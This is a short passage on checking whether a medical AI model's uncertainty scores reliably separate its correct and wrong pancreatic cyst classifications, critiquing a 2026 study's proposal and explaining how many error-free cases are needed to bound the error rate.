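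Breaking the errors down by known categories as well can reveal some of these cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 170 cysts. Its average uncertainty was 0.72 for correct predictions and 0.78 for wrong ones, which was a statistically significant difference. But the average was nearly the same for low-risk cysts (0.73) and high-risk cysts (0.76), although the model misclassified 19% of the low-risk cysts and 57% of the high-risk ones.

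The researchers propose that clinicians rely on the model when it classifies a cyst as low-risk with low uncertainty. By their figures, the model classified 123 cysts as low-risk, but 36 of those were high-risk. The proposal is safe only if requiring low uncertainty excludes nearly all of those 36, which is doubtful given such a small difference in the averages.

The low-variance group needs the largest sample, because a deployed system will act on those predictions without human review. Even if 300 independent cases contain no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that makes 10,000 such predictions a day would make about 100 serious errors daily.
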